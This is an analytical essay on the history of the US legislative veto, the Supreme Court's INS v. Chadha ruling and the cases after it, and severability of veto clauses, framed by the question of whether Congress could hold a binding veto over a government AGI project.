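# Congressional approval and disapproval of executive decisions after INS v. Chadha, and the case of AGI

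## Delegated power, resolutions and the legislative veto before 1983

A legislative veto is a clause in a United States statute that lets one house of Congress, both houses or a committee cancel an executive decision without presenting anything to the President. Congress first enacted one in 1932 and over the next fifty years put them in nearly 200 statutes, covering matters from the deportation of individual foreigners to the use of troops abroad. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that the legislative veto was unconstitutional, and Congress has had to use substitutes since. Judging those substitutes requires knowing what the legislative veto did and why presidents who disliked it kept signing it into law.

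### Delegation, and how to take a decision back

Legislative vetoes grew out of delegation, in which a statute gives the President or an agency power to decide matters Congress could have decided itself. Congress delegates partly because there are too many individual matters for it to pass a law on each. Before 1940, a foreigner facing deportation could get relief only through a private bill, an act of Congress for one named person. Fisher (1993), in *The Legislative Veto*, recounts how the administration persuaded Congress to let the Attorney General grant that relief instead. During the Second World War, Congress also found it impractical to pass a law for every naval base.

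Congress can delegate a power by statute, but it must pass a second statute to reverse a particular use of that power, and the President who made the decision can veto it. When Franklin Roosevelt proposed this arrangement in the late 1930s for his plans to reorganize the government, members of the House objected because they would be giving the power away by an ordinary majority and could recover it only with a two-thirds vote.

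Justice Byron White, who dissented in the 1983 case, said the ruling left Congress with a Hobson's choice. It could keep the power and try to write laws detailed enough for every circumstance, or delegate the power and lose control of what followed. White also doubted that Congress could wait and repair bad decisions later. Quoting an earlier law review article, he pointed out that a late correction can itself do harm. If Congress cancels an arms sale after the government has agreed to it, for example, relations with the buyer suffer.

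### Resolutions, presentment and the override

Most of the later argument depends on which kind of measure Congress uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Bills, Resolutions, Nominations, and Treaties* (2025) describes four kinds. Bills and joint resolutions must pass both houses in identical form and then go to the President, and they have the same legal force once enacted (joint resolutions that propose constitutional amendments do not go to the President). A concurrent resolution passes both houses but does not go to the President; Congress uses it for joint business such as the annual budget resolution. A simple resolution passes only one house, which typically uses it to adopt its rules or discipline a member. Neither a concurrent nor a simple resolution has the force of law.

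Two constitutional rules underlie this scheme. Bicameralism requires a law to pass both the House and the Senate. Presentment requires a measure passed by both houses to go to the President, who may sign or veto it. James Madison worried at the Constitutional Convention of 1787 that Congress might bypass the President by calling a law a "resolution" or a "vote", so the delegates added a second clause extending presentment to every order, resolution or vote that needs the agreement of both houses, except on adjournment. Read literally, the clause would cover concurrent resolutions too, but Congress settled on a looser reading. A Senate report of 1897 concluded that a resolution had to go to the President only if its content was "legislative in its character and effect", whatever its label.

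A vetoed measure becomes law only if two-thirds of each house pass it again. With every seat filled and every member voting, 146 representatives or 34 senators can therefore uphold a President's decision. Ballotpedia (2023) counted 2,585 vetoes in US history, of which Congress had overridden 112, or 4 percent.

Congress can also fail to override a veto of a bill that had broad support when it passed. In December 2025 President Trump vetoed one bill to fund a water pipeline in Colorado and another to give the Miccosukee Tribe more control over part of the Everglades. According to CBS News' *House fails to override Trump's vetoes of 2 bills that passed unanimously*, both bills had passed both chambers without a single opposing vote. The House then voted 248 to 177 and 236 to 188 to override, falling 36 and 47 votes short. Axios' *House Republicans vote to sustain Trump vetoes* (2026) reports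 that the votes took place on January 8 and that a large group of Republicans changed sides. These were small local bills, and a President defending a major decision of his own would presumably find it even easier to keep the support of the third of one chamber needed to sustain a veto.

### The forms of the veto

The legislative veto lowered that threshold. Congress passed a statute in the ordinary way, with the President's signature, and included a provision that allowed a later vote, short of passing a law, to block executive action. These provisions commonly took one of four forms.

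| Form | Vote needed | A statute that used it |
|---|---|---|
| One-house veto | Simple resolution of disapproval in either house | Defense authorization act for 1974: either house could disapprove national defense contracts above $25 million |
| Two-house veto | Concurrent resolution of disapproval | National Emergencies Act of 1976: the two houses could end an emergency that the President had declared |
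| Committee veto | Refusal by a committee | Navy legislation of 1944: the Navy could not acquire land until the Naval Affairs Committees of Congress had agreed |
| Approval by resolution | Resolutions of approval in both houses | Department of Energy act of 1978: financing above $50 million for a demonstration facility needed the consent of both houses |

Under the one-house and two-house forms, the executive could go ahead if Congress did nothing, but under the approval form either chamber could block a proposal by not acting. For that reason the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) does not count approval clauses as vetoes in the strict sense, though it treats them as working the same way. Congress also tried a few hybrids, including the "one-and-a-half house veto", which took effect if one house voted to disapprove and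 the other took no action.

The legislative veto let Congress block executive decisions with far fewer votes than it needs to override a President's veto. If every member voted, a one-house veto required 218 representatives or 51 senators, while an override requires both 290 representatives and 67 senators. A committee veto required only a majority of the committee.

### From Cushing to Carter

The legal argument for the legislative veto is older than the veto itself. In 1854 Isaac Bowman was claiming half-pay owed to his father. After the administration rejected the claim, the Senate and the House each passed a resolution referring it to the Secretary of the Interior to be paid. Attorney General Caleb Cushing concluded that these resolutions did not bind a Secretary who still thought the claim invalid, because Congress could command an official only by bill or joint resolution. He allowed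 an exception if an earlier law had made the official answerable to a resolution of one house, since the President had consented to the coercion by approving that law. Defenders of the legislative veto relied on some version of this idea for more than a century.

Congress made modest use of resolutions to direct the executive in the first years of the twentieth century. A 1903 law provided for simple resolutions directing the Secretary of Commerce to investigate and report, and a 1905 law provided for similar direction of the Secretary of War by concurrent resolution. Nobody's legal rights depended on these resolutions. Congress then tried to give its Joint Committee on Printing a say over what executive agencies could publish, but in 1920 President Woodrow Wilson vetoed the appropriation bill that contained the clause.

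The legislative veto proper began with President Herbert Hoover, who wanted to merge and rearrange federal agencies and had no faith that Congress would do it through ordinary bills. In his first annual message, in 1929, he proposed that Congress delegate the job to him, subject either to a joint committee's approval or to revision by Congress within a limited time. By 1932 the Depression had made cutting government spending urgent, and many members of Congress doubted their own ability to do it. Senator David Reed told his colleagues that if the country had ever needed a Mussolini, it needed one now. The law Hoover signed on June 30, 1932 let him reorganize agencies by executive order. Each order had to wait sixty days before Congress, during which either house could cancel it by simple resolution.

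As Fisher points out, this was a good bargain for Hoover. His orders would take effect unless somebody stopped them, and Congress could not bury them in committee, filibuster them or amend them. Hoover (1932), in *Special Message to Congress on Reorganization of the Executive Branch*, submitted orders regrouping 58 agencies and parts of agencies with yearly appropriations of about $700 million, but not until December 9, after he had lost the election. On January 19, 1933, the House disapproved all eleven orders, preferring to leave the work to Roosevelt.

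Five days later Hoover turned against the device and vetoed a spending bill that required a joint committee to approve any tax refund above $20,000. His message, *Veto of a Bill To Supply Deficiency and Supplemental Appropriations* (Hoover, 1933), came with an opinion by Attorney General William Mitchell. Mitchell argued that if granting refunds was executive work, members of Congress could not do it, and if it was legislative work, a committee still could not do it, because a committee cannot make law. He also said that the one-house veto of 1932 raised a "grave question" of validity. He accepted that Congress could delay an executive order from taking effect, or could pass a law withdrawing the President's authority. Congress can still do both.

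A majority of the House voted to override Hoover's veto, but the 193 to 158 result, recorded in Voteview's *72nd Congress > House > Vote 105*, was 41 votes short. Hoover's position had changed considerably since 1929, when he offered Congress a joint committee with power to approve executive acts. That offer was close to what his Attorney General condemned in 1933.

Roosevelt's conduct was no more consistent. He told Congress in 1938 that a resolution short of a law could express only "congressional sentiment", but gave way when the House refused to delegate power on those terms, and in 1939 he signed a reorganization law with a two-house veto. The Lend-Lease Act of 1941 gave him emergency authority that Congress could end by concurrent resolution. He signed it without objecting in public, but wrote privately to Attorney General Robert Jackson that he had done so "in spite of a clearly unconstitutional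 provision contained in it", because the emergency was so great. Jackson published the memorandum only in 1953, explaining that an earlier release would have delighted Roosevelt's opponents, who had made the same constitutional argument against the bill, and embarrassed the friends who had defended it. Congress attached legislative vetoes to more than thirty wartime grants of power.

Presidents after World War II objected mainly to the committee form of the legislative veto, but the alternative could be having to get a new law for each decision. In January 1951 Congress barred the military departments from transferring land or buildings without a new law each time. Harry Truman complained of the delay. Congress then passed a bill that replaced the bar with a requirement that the departments come into agreement with the Armed Services Committees. Truman vetoed it in May but signed another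 bill with the same requirement in September. In 1955 Dwight Eisenhower signed a defense appropriation containing a committee veto but announced that the executive branch would regard the clause as invalid.

The great expansion came later. A count that the Supreme Court quoted in *Chadha* shows how steep it was:

| Period | Statutes that gained veto clauses |
|---|---|
| 1932–1939 | 5 |
| 1940–1949 | 19 |
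| 1950–1959 | 34 |
| 1960–1969 | 49 |
| 1970–1975 | 89 |

That makes 196 statutes with 295 provisions, and more than half of the provisions date from the last six years. By then Congress and Richard Nixon were fighting over war powers and impoundment, the President's refusal to spend money Congress had appropriated. The War Powers Resolution of 1973, which became law over Nixon's veto, let Congress order troops out of foreign hostilities by concurrent resolution. A 1974 budget law, which Nixon signed, let either house cancel a temporary delay in spending. White reported that the two houses had used this clause against 65 delays without protest from the executive.

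Jimmy Carter announced in 1978 that he considered all legislative vetoes unconstitutional. His administration would notify Congress, wait out the stated period, consider what Congress said and do as it thought best. On the same day, reporters asked Attorney General Griffin Bell what would happen if both houses voted down a pending arms sale to the Middle East. Bell said that the President would not be bound but could abide by the vote out of comity, the courtesy one branch of government owes another. A year earlier, Bell had written an opinion defending the one-house veto in the law that let the President reorganize executive agencies, a power Carter wanted to keep.

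The Supreme Court noted that eleven presidents, from Wilson to Reagan, had gone on record against legislative vetoes. Fisher, who worked for Congress's research service and thought the 1983 ruling a mistake, stresses that presidents asked for the delegated powers and accepted the conditions attached to them. He is clearly right about the reorganization and deportation laws, and White added that Kennedy and Johnson proposed veto clauses themselves. The War Powers Resolution was an exception, since Congress passed it over the President's veto. What presidents said about the law also tended to follow what they needed at the time, so their statements are poor evidence on either side of the constitutional question.

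Lower courts had begun to disagree about the legislative veto. In *Atkins v. United States*, the court upheld a one-house veto over the President's recommendations on federal salaries, reasoning that Congress may attach conditions to the power it delegates. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., then struck down one-house, two-house and committee vetoes in several cases.

The same problem of control would arise, with far more at stake, if the government set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. A national AGI project is a program to build AGI that the federal government runs, owns or directs, probably in secret. The question is whether Congress could hold a binding veto over such a project, meaning any power that would let Congress or one house stop the training or deployment of an AGI that the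 President wants.

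## What INS v. Chadha decided and whether its reasoning holds

Jagdish Chadha was born in Kenya to a family of Indian origin and came to the United States in 1966 with a student visa and a British passport. When the visa expired in June 1972, he had no country to return to. Postell (2026) explains in *Chevron and Chadha* that independent Kenya gave citizenship to people born there only if one of their parents had also been born there, and that a British immigration law of 1971 shut out people in Chadha's position. In October 1973, the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS), a division of the Justice Department, moved to deport him.

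According to the Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Chadha conceded that he had overstayed his visa and asked the Attorney General to suspend his deportation. The immigration statute allowed this for a person of good character who had lived in the country for seven years and would suffer "extreme hardship" if deported. An immigration judge found in June 1974 that Chadha qualified. The INS then had to report the suspension to Congress, and either house had until the end of its next session to pass a resolution against the suspension. If neither did, the Attorney General had to cancel the deportation proceedings, and Chadha could stay permanently.

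Congress did nothing for almost a year and a half. On December 12, 1975, a week before the time ran out, Representative Joshua Eilberg introduced a resolution against permanent residence for six people, including Chadha. The House passed it four days later without debate or a recorded vote. Nobody had printed the resolution or shown it to the other members. Eilberg told them that his committee had reviewed 340 cases and thought these six did not meet the statutory requirements, particularly on hardship. It is not clear that members understood what they were voting on. When a colleague asked about a similar resolution a year earlier, Eilberg had assured him that it did not contradict the Attorney General, although its only effect was to overrule the Attorney General's decision.

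An immigration judge ordered Chadha's deportation in November 1976, saying he had no authority to rule on the constitutional question. When Chadha appealed to the federal courts, the INS agreed with him that the veto clause was invalid, so the House and Senate stepped in to defend it. On June 23, 1983, seven of the nine justices ruled for Chadha. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for six of them, and Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result on a narrower ground. White dissented, as did Justice William Rehnquist, who wrote on the separate question of whether the power to suspend deportations could survive without the veto.

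### Burger's argument

Burger's reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The Constitution allows Congress to exercise legislative power in only one way, by a majority of both houses followed by presentment to the President.
2. A vote in Congress is an exercise of legislative power if it has the "purpose and effect of altering the legal rights, duties ..." outside the legislative branch.
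3. The House resolution did this, because it obliged the Attorney General to deport a man who would otherwise have stayed.
4. The resolution therefore needed the agreement of both houses and presentment to the President. It had only the vote of the House.

The second premise is broad. Burger counted the Attorney General and other executive officials among the persons whose duties the House had altered, so a resolution can be legislative even if it affects no private citizen. A resolution telling a government laboratory to halt an AI training run would be legislation by this test, because it would change the duties of the officials in charge.

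### One procedure

Burger took the first premise from the text of Article I, which he read as setting out "a single, finely wrought and exhaustively considered, procedure". He argued that the framers wanted presentment so that the President could defend his office against Congress and stop bad laws passed in haste, and two houses so that each would check the other. James Wilson, a delegate in 1787, warned that a single house has no check except "the virtue & good sense of those who compose it". The House's handling of the six deportations is a fair example of what worried him.

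Burger also listed when the Constitution lets one house act alone with legal force. The House can impeach officials, and the Senate can try them, confirm or reject appointments, and approve treaties. Because the framers had written out each of these exceptions, Burger refused to infer another.

White agreed that a bill needs both houses and presentment, and he called this part of the opinion "entirely unexceptionable". But he thought it did not resolve the case, because a legislative veto can only block something the executive has proposed, and so does not make law any more than a President's veto of a bill does. He also argued that most of the listed exceptions are not legislative powers, so they are weak evidence of what Congress may reserve to itself by statute.

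White also had some historical support. In 1789 the First Congress, which included many of the framers, re-enacted the Northwest Ordinance. The ordinance let the governor and judges of a territory adopt laws that stayed in force unless Congress disapproved. The House passed resolutions against territorial laws in 1795 and 1800. The Senate did not agree to either, but White found no sign that anyone expected to present them to the President. He admitted that this history did not settle the matter. Congress had direct charge of the territories, so the practice may be weak evidence of its power over the President's own departments.

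White also argued, more interestingly, that the clause preserved everything bicameralism and presentment exist to protect. Under the old system of private bills, a deportable foreigner could stay only if the House, the Senate and the President all agreed (leaving aside overrides). Under the veto clause, the foreigner could stay only if the Attorney General proposed suspending the deportation and neither house objected, so the executive and each house could still block the change. Burger objected in a footnote that this would let Congress enact executive proposals "by mere silence". He accepted that members need not debate a law before passing it, but held that the Constitution guarantees them the opportunity.

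White and Burger measured the effect of the House's veto from different baselines. White started from the law before the Attorney General acted, when Chadha was deportable, so he thought the House had refused to change Chadha's status. Burger asked what would have happened if the House had done nothing, and concluded that it had taken away Chadha's right to remain. White's baseline fits the wording of this statute well, since the Attorney General could not cancel a deportation until both houses had let the period pass. But it does not fit every legislative veto, because a resolution ordering troops home or ending an emergency already in force stops something that is under way. White himself granted that a two-house veto "may present a different question", because a proposal could then take effect even though one house had voted against it.

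### What counts as legislative

The second premise is the weakest part of the opinion. If changing people's legal rights is legislation, executive agencies legislate constantly. White pointed out that agency rules far outnumber acts of Congress, have the force of law and can displace state laws. Congress often delegates this power with no more guidance than a phrase such as "public interest" or "just and reasonable". Before Chadha, the Supreme Court had found an unconstitutional delegation in only two cases, both in 1935.

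The Court had even upheld a law that let farm producers veto marketing orders issued by the Secretary of Agriculture. White said this led to the "odd result" that Congress could apparently give private citizens or an independent agency a veto over suspended deportations, but could not keep one for itself.

Burger answered, again in a footnote, that the Attorney General does not legislate when he carries out a statute, even if his work may "resemble" lawmaking. He must stay within limits that Congress set and the courts can enforce, while nothing comparable restrains a one-house veto.

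White found a flaw in this argument. A few pages later, replying to Powell, Burger remarked that he knew of no case in which a federal court had reviewed a decision to *suspend* a deportation, since nobody involved had a reason or a right to appeal. So the judicial check that was supposed to distinguish the Attorney General from the House did not exist for the decision before the Court.

White is right about that, but the statute gave the Attorney General criteria to apply (seven years' residence, good character and hardship) and gave the House none. A House resolution had only to state that the House did not favor the suspension. An official who ignores the criteria therefore breaks the law, even if nobody can sue him, while a house that votes on a whim does not. This difference shrinks as delegations become vaguer, because an official told only to serve the public interest is hardly more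 constrained than the House was.

### Powell's narrower ground

Powell disputed the third premise. In his view, the House had acted as a court, because it applied criteria already in the statute to six named people and concluded that the INS had decided wrongly, rather than making a general rule. Unlike a court or an agency, it gave Chadha no hearing and no right to a lawyer. Powell compared this to one house of Congress convicting a person whom a court had acquitted.

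Burger conceded that the vote had "a judicial cast" but thought the analogy failed, because no court could have heard an appeal against a decision in Chadha's favor. Powell replied that this did not matter, because the House had still taken on a job that normally belongs to an impartial tribunal. Powell's account seems a more natural description of what happened in December 1975. The one reason Eilberg gave the House was that the six did not meet the statutory requirements, and judges decide whether a person meets a legal standard.

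The choice of legal ground determined how many other statutes would fall. Powell noted that Congress considered its veto clauses essential, and he wanted to leave the other clauses for later cases. White, who would have upheld the deportation clause, agreed that a narrow ruling would have done less harm. He called it "irresponsible" to strike down a whole class of statutes based on an untypical and unattractive example. Under Powell's approach, the constitutionality of a veto over an arms sale or a weapons program would have remained open, because neither involves deciding an individual's case.

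### Can Congress manage without it?

White offered some evidence for his prediction that Congress would have to choose between hopelessly detailed laws and abdication. In 1979 the INS proposed regulations listing the factors its officers should weigh when they used their discretion under various parts of the immigration statute. It abandoned the proposal in 1981, explaining that no list could foresee all the circumstances. Congress was unlikely to do better than the agency that handled these cases every day.

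Burger did not deny that the veto was useful. He replied mainly that a useful procedure is still invalid if the Constitution forbids it, since the framers "ranked other values higher than efficiency". He also thought White had exaggerated the damage, because Congress still had "abundant means to oversee and control its administrative creatures", such as formal reporting requirements and authorizations that expire after a fixed time. Waiting periods, which the Court had approved in 1941, also remained lawful.

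White answered that hearings and investigations would turn Congress into a "think tank or debating society" if it had no power to act on them, and that a waiting period only gives it time to pass a new law. He is right that neither can stop a President who is determined to go ahead. An expiry date is different because once a power lapses, the President needs a new law, and either house can refuse to pass one. Burger mentioned expiry dates only in a footnote, but they are probably his opinion's best answer to White.

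It is harder to say how much control Congress lost. Congress had disapproved 23 of the 115 reorganization plans that presidents submitted under veto clauses, a substantial share. Its control over agency rules is less clear. Antonin Scalia, then a law professor and later a Supreme Court justice, told a House subcommittee in 1981 that Congress did not have time to review them. Postell disagrees and points to a 1975 energy law under which presidents submitted eleven proposals. Committees examined them carefully and several went to a roll-call vote, though Congress overturned none. He adds that the possibility of a veto probably encouraged agencies to consult members before acting. That is plausible, but such influence leaves few traces and cannot be measured by counting vetoes.

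### How far the rule reaches

The ruling in *Chadha* applied to more than deportations and one-house vetoes. Thirteen days later, on July 6, 1983, the Court summarily affirmed the lower court's judgments in two more cases, meaning that it upheld them without hearing argument or writing an opinion. These facts come from White's (1983) dissent in *Process Gas Consumers Group v. Consumer Energy Council*.

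The courts struck down the vetoes in both cases. In the first, the two houses had agreed in 1978, after months of deadlock over how to deregulate natural gas prices, to try a new pricing scheme on a small class of industrial users. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission could later propose extending the scheme to others, but either house could veto the proposal. The other case, known in the lower court as *Consumers Union v. FTC*, concerned a 1980 law that let the two houses together block rules issued by the Federal Trade Commission.

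These cases removed the limits that Powell had wanted to preserve. The vetoes applied to general regulations, so Congress was not judging individuals. The trade commission clause required a vote of both houses, so it satisfied bicameralism and failed only for lack of presentment to the President.

White thought the reasoning had "a particularly hollow ring" for independent agencies. The President does not direct them from day to day and cannot veto their rules, so a veto by Congress takes no power from him. White argued that without the congressional veto, these agencies would in practice answer to neither branch. His objection is good if presentment serves only to protect the President, but weaker if it also protects the public from ill-considered laws, a purpose White had acknowledged in his *Chadha* dissent.

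Congress also tried acting through an officer it could remove. The deficit law at issue in the Supreme Court's *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) set a ceiling on the federal deficit that fell to zero by 1991, and required cuts across most of the budget if the deficit exceeded it. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, the GAO, specified the cuts. As the Los Angeles Times' *Key Deficit-Law Provision Voided* reported, Burger's majority struck down this arrangement because only Congress could remove the Comptroller General, and Congress may not keep that power over an officer who carries out the law. According to the GAO's *The Supreme Court's Ruling in Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), Congress was considering replacements for the mechanism later in the same month as the ruling.

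Congress tried a more inventive scheme in 1986, when it agreed to transfer the two large airports serving Washington, D.C., from the federal government to a regional authority. In return, the authority had to set up a board of review of nine members of Congress, who could veto decisions of the authority's directors. The plan had some legal backing from the Justice Department, which had looked at three versions of such a board and judged one of them constitutional, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Citizens for Abate. of A. Noise v. Airports Auth* (1989).

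In *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991), the Supreme Court held the board unconstitutional by six votes to three. It reasoned that agents of Congress could not exercise the board's power if that power was executive, and that if it was legislative, Congress had to pass a bill through both houses and present it to the President. The Court accepted that this board might prove harmless, but saw in it a "blueprint for extensive expansion of the legislative power".

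The dilemma fixes much of what was wrong with *Chadha*'s reasoning. Burger had to show that the House vote was legislative, and White and Powell both had good reasons to doubt that it was. After 1991 the classification hardly matters, because Congress loses either way. A panel of senators and representatives with power to veto the deployment of a government AI system would be invalid for the same reason, even if the statute placed the panel inside the project and called its members directors.

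### Whether the Court should overrule it

Postell, a political scientist at Hillsdale College, argues that *Chadha* is wrong by its own standards. Most critics have followed White and complained that Burger was too rigid about how modern government works. Postell accepts the rigid approach but says that Burger applied it only to the House's veto and not to the delegation of power to the Attorney General. Under the nondelegation doctrine, the Constitution forbids Congress to give away its legislative power. Courts nevertheless uphold very broad statutes, on the theory that agencies carrying them out are not making law. Postell reasons that if the Attorney General is not making law when he suspends a deportation, the House is not making law when it reverses the suspension, and presentment, which applies only to lawmaking, is not required. He concludes that the Court must either enforce the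 nondelegation doctrine or allow the legislative veto.

He would prefer real limits on delegation, and wants *Chadha* reversed only if the Court will not impose them. He thinks the moment is right because of *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision that ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The justices acknowledged there that some statutes give an agency discretion rather than a meaning for courts to find. Peter McCutchen had reached a similar conclusion in 1994 with a different argument. He conceded that the legislative veto was unconstitutional taken alone, but defended it as "constitutional damage control", one irregularity making up for another.

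Some of the ruling's supporters have noticed the same problem. Theodore Olson, a Justice Department official under Reagan, welcomed *Chadha* in 1983 as a halt to the erosion of presidential authority. Years later he called it curious that the Court had held that Congress could make law only through the full procedure, while implicitly allowing Congress to delegate lawmaking to the executive.

The best defense of the ruling is that once Congress delegates authority to another branch, that branch has to exercise it. This defense does not depend on Burger's definition. Scalia gave a version of it to a House subcommittee in 1976, when he was at the Justice Department. He said Congress can control policy by writing detailed laws, but if it delegates authority and keeps a veto, it "will be executing the law" as well as writing it. Hoover's Attorney General had said much the same about tax refunds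 in 1933. On this argument, the House was not free to step in even if Postell is right that the Attorney General was not legislating in Chadha's case.

Postell sees the difficulty and tries to find a third category. Drawing on other legal scholars, he suggests that filling in what a vague statute leaves open is neither making law nor merely carrying it out, and that since agencies can do this, Congress can too. White had suggested something similar in a footnote to his dissent, where he wrote that courts might treat a resolution of disapproval as authoritative evidence of what the original statute meant, if that statute had provided for such resolutions.

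This works tolerably well for a regulation that defines a phrase like "unfair or deceptive", but much less well for a single decision. The House's vote against Chadha did not clarify the meaning of "extreme hardship", and a vote to stop an arms sale or shut down a laboratory would not clarify a statute's meaning either. Postell is right that Burger's opinion is inconsistent, but that does not resolve the 1991 dilemma, so it does not show that Congress may take over decisions it has delegated to someone else.

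The Court has shown little interest in reopening the question. When Chief Justice John Roberts was a White House lawyer in 1983, he ridiculed a congressman's proposal for a "conference on power-sharing" after the ruling, remarking that one had already taken place in Philadelphia in 1787. Postell notes that in a 2025 opinion on delegation, Justice Brett Kavanaugh repeated Burger's footnote about agencies and lawmaking.

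In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against President Trump's emergency tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. The 1977 statute he relied on had originally contained a legislative veto. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in a concurring opinion that once a court reads a doubtful statute as giving the President a power, Congress may find it almost impossible to get that power back, because the President will veto any attempt. He wanted courts to read such statutes narrowly. Justice Brett Kavanaugh replied in dissent that Congress could still limit the tariffs through appropriations or new legislation. Neither proposed bringing back the legislative veto.

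## What remains of a statute when its veto clause falls

A court that strikes down a veto clause must also decide whether the power Congress attached it to survives. If the court removes only the veto, the executive has more freedom than Congress agreed to, but removing the power as well may undo a delegation that Congress would have made anyway. Lawyers call this issue severability, and courts approach it by asking whether Congress would have granted the power without the veto.

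### The Attorney General's power in Chadha

Lawyers for the House and Senate argued in *Chadha* that Congress would not have given the Attorney General the power to suspend deportations without a veto over its use. If the veto was invalid, they said, the power was too, so Chadha would have to leave the country however the Court ruled. They argued that he therefore had no standing to sue, since winning would gain him nothing. Rehnquist, in a dissent that White joined, agreed that the power could not survive without the veto.

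Chief Justice Burger's majority opinion began with the immigration statute's severability clause, under which "the remainder of the Act" would stand if a court held any "particular provision" invalid. Burger read the clause as creating a presumption that the Court could strike down the veto without ending the executive power it limited. He then asked whether the statute's history was enough to overcome that presumption.

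Congress first handled requests for relief from deportation through private bills, which it found burdensome. Representative Martin Dies complained in 1937 that the House had spent more than five hours on four such bills without finishing any. In 1940 Congress let the Attorney General suspend deportations, subject to a two-house veto. In 1948 it required both houses to approve each suspension, but within a year the House Judiciary Committee reported that it could not cope with thousands of cases a year. Congress adopted the one-house veto in 1952. Chief Justice Burger found too little evidence that Congress would have gone back to private bills if it had known it could not have the veto.

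Rehnquist noticed that, in the same history, Congress had repeatedly refused to give the executive complete discretion, and each version of the law kept some form of congressional control. He also cited older cases in which the Court refused to strike an exception from a statute and so extend the general rule to the cases it had excluded. By removing the veto, he argued, the Court was allowing suspensions even when one house objected, which Congress had never authorized.

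Rehnquist seems to have the better reading of the history, since Burger could not point to a time when Congress had offered the power to suspend deportations without keeping some control over its use. But Burger did not need such an example, because the severability clause put the burden of proof on the other side. Congress's history of irritation with private bills left enough doubt for the presumption of severability to hold. The Attorney General also still had to report each suspension to Congress and wait, so Congress could still pass a law to block it.

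### The test in Alaska Airlines

Courts now apply the test from the Supreme Court's *Alaska Airlines, Inc. v. Brock* (1987). When Congress deregulated air travel in 1978, it required established airlines to give hiring preference to experienced workers who lost their jobs at other carriers over the next ten years. The Secretary of Labor could issue regulations for the program, and either house of Congress could veto them. Fourteen airlines argued that the invalid veto made the whole program invalid, including their duty to hire.

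Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for a unanimous Court, began by discounting one of Burger's arguments for severing the deportation veto, that the rest of the law was "fully operative" without it. Blackmun pointed out that this is true of almost any legislative veto, because Congress always expected the statute to operate when it chose not to object. This fact is therefore weak evidence of what Congress wanted.

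Blackmun asked whether the statute would still work as Congress intended. A court should consider how much the veto mattered to the original bargain and what kind of power Congress had delegated. Some delegations, he wrote, may have been "so controversial or so broad" that Congress would have refused to make them without strong oversight. If the court concludes that Congress would not have enacted the rest of the statute without the veto, it must strike down the delegated power too. Otherwise it must sever the veto and keep the rest.

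The airlines had a weak case under this test. The statute specified who had to hire whom, and the Secretary's regulations did not add much. Members of Congress had talked at length about protecting workers and had paid little attention to the veto.

Lower courts have generally severed legislative vetoes since then, according to the Congressional Research Service. They had often done so earlier. A Justice Department brief describes a 1985 ruling on federal salaries in which a district court removed a one-house veto but left the President's power to set alternative pay plans. The burden of proof again favored the executive, because the challengers had failed to show that Congress would have withheld the power without the veto.

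Until courts or Congress settled the matter, the doubt caused trouble. Congress had reserved vetoes over the local government of Washington, D.C. According to a White House file in the Reagan Library, the city could not enter the bond market while its legal authority was uncertain and had to arrange short-term borrowing instead. A man charged with sexual assaults argued that prosecutors should have used a more lenient law passed by the city council, because Congress's veto of that law was void. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Vetoes After Chadha* (2005) recounts that Congress replaced several of the city vetoes with joint resolutions of disapproval in 1984.

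### When the power fell too

The President's authority to delay spending is the main example of a power that did not survive. The 1974 budget law let him defer appropriated money until the end of the fiscal year unless either house objected. In November 1985 Ronald Reagan signed an appropriation for the Department of Housing and Urban Development and then deferred four portions of it. The city of New Haven and others sued, arguing that without the congressional veto he had no power to defer the money.

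The federal appeals court in Washington agreed in *City of New Haven v. United States* (1987), in an opinion by Judge Harry Edwards. Congress had passed the law to stop impoundment, and the trial judge had searched the record and found nobody in Congress who supported letting the President defer spending without at least a one-house veto. Edwards thought it "simply untenable" that a Congress trying to limit this power would have granted it without a check.

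Severing the veto would also have reversed the burden of action. A House report from the 1970s explained that one house should be enough to stop a deferral because Congress had already passed a law appropriating the money. Without the veto, Congress would have had to pass a second law to have the first carried out, and the President could have vetoed the second.

Edwards contrasted the budget law with the airline program, which his court had considered before the Supreme Court did. The veto was almost an afterthought in the airline program, whereas Congress had argued about little except how to control the President when it wrote the budget law. The deportation statute falls somewhere between the two, which may be why Burger and Rehnquist could both make respectable arguments.

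The President kept a separate power to defer spending for administrative reasons. In Edwards's example, the President could delay money for a highway if bad weather held up construction, but not because he thought the highway would cause inflation. Congress wrote this limit into law later in 1987. By the time of the appeal, Congress had already overturned Reagan's four deferrals in a statute he signed, so the ruling released no money. The court decided the case anyway because the administration intended to keep using the disputed power.

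### Emergencies without a veto

Congress removed the veto over emergency powers but left the delegation of those powers in place. According to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, roughly 150 statutory provisions give the executive emergency authority, and many take effect when the President declares an emergency. Congress meant the two-house veto in the National Emergencies Act of 1976 to check this authority. The Niskanen Center's *There's Bipartisan Consensus on Reforming the National Emergency System* explains that any member of either house could use expedited procedures to bring a resolution ending an emergency to the floor.

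A year later Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President block or regulate foreign transactions during an emergency. Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto* (2026) describes how its original veto worked. If Congress ended the emergency by concurrent resolution, it could specify that the President's economic powers ended too. The Senate could not filibuster the resolution, because the law required each house to vote after three days of debate.

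In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution "enacted into law". This satisfied *Chadha*, but it also let the President veto any attempt to end an emergency he had declared. Ending one against his wishes now takes two-thirds of each house, rather than the simple majority of each that was enough before.

The act's other limits do not make up for this. An emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the President publishes a notice continuing it. The law still requires each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency, though the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* contrasts this requirement with actual practice. Dozens of emergencies under IEEPA are still in effect, including the first, which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

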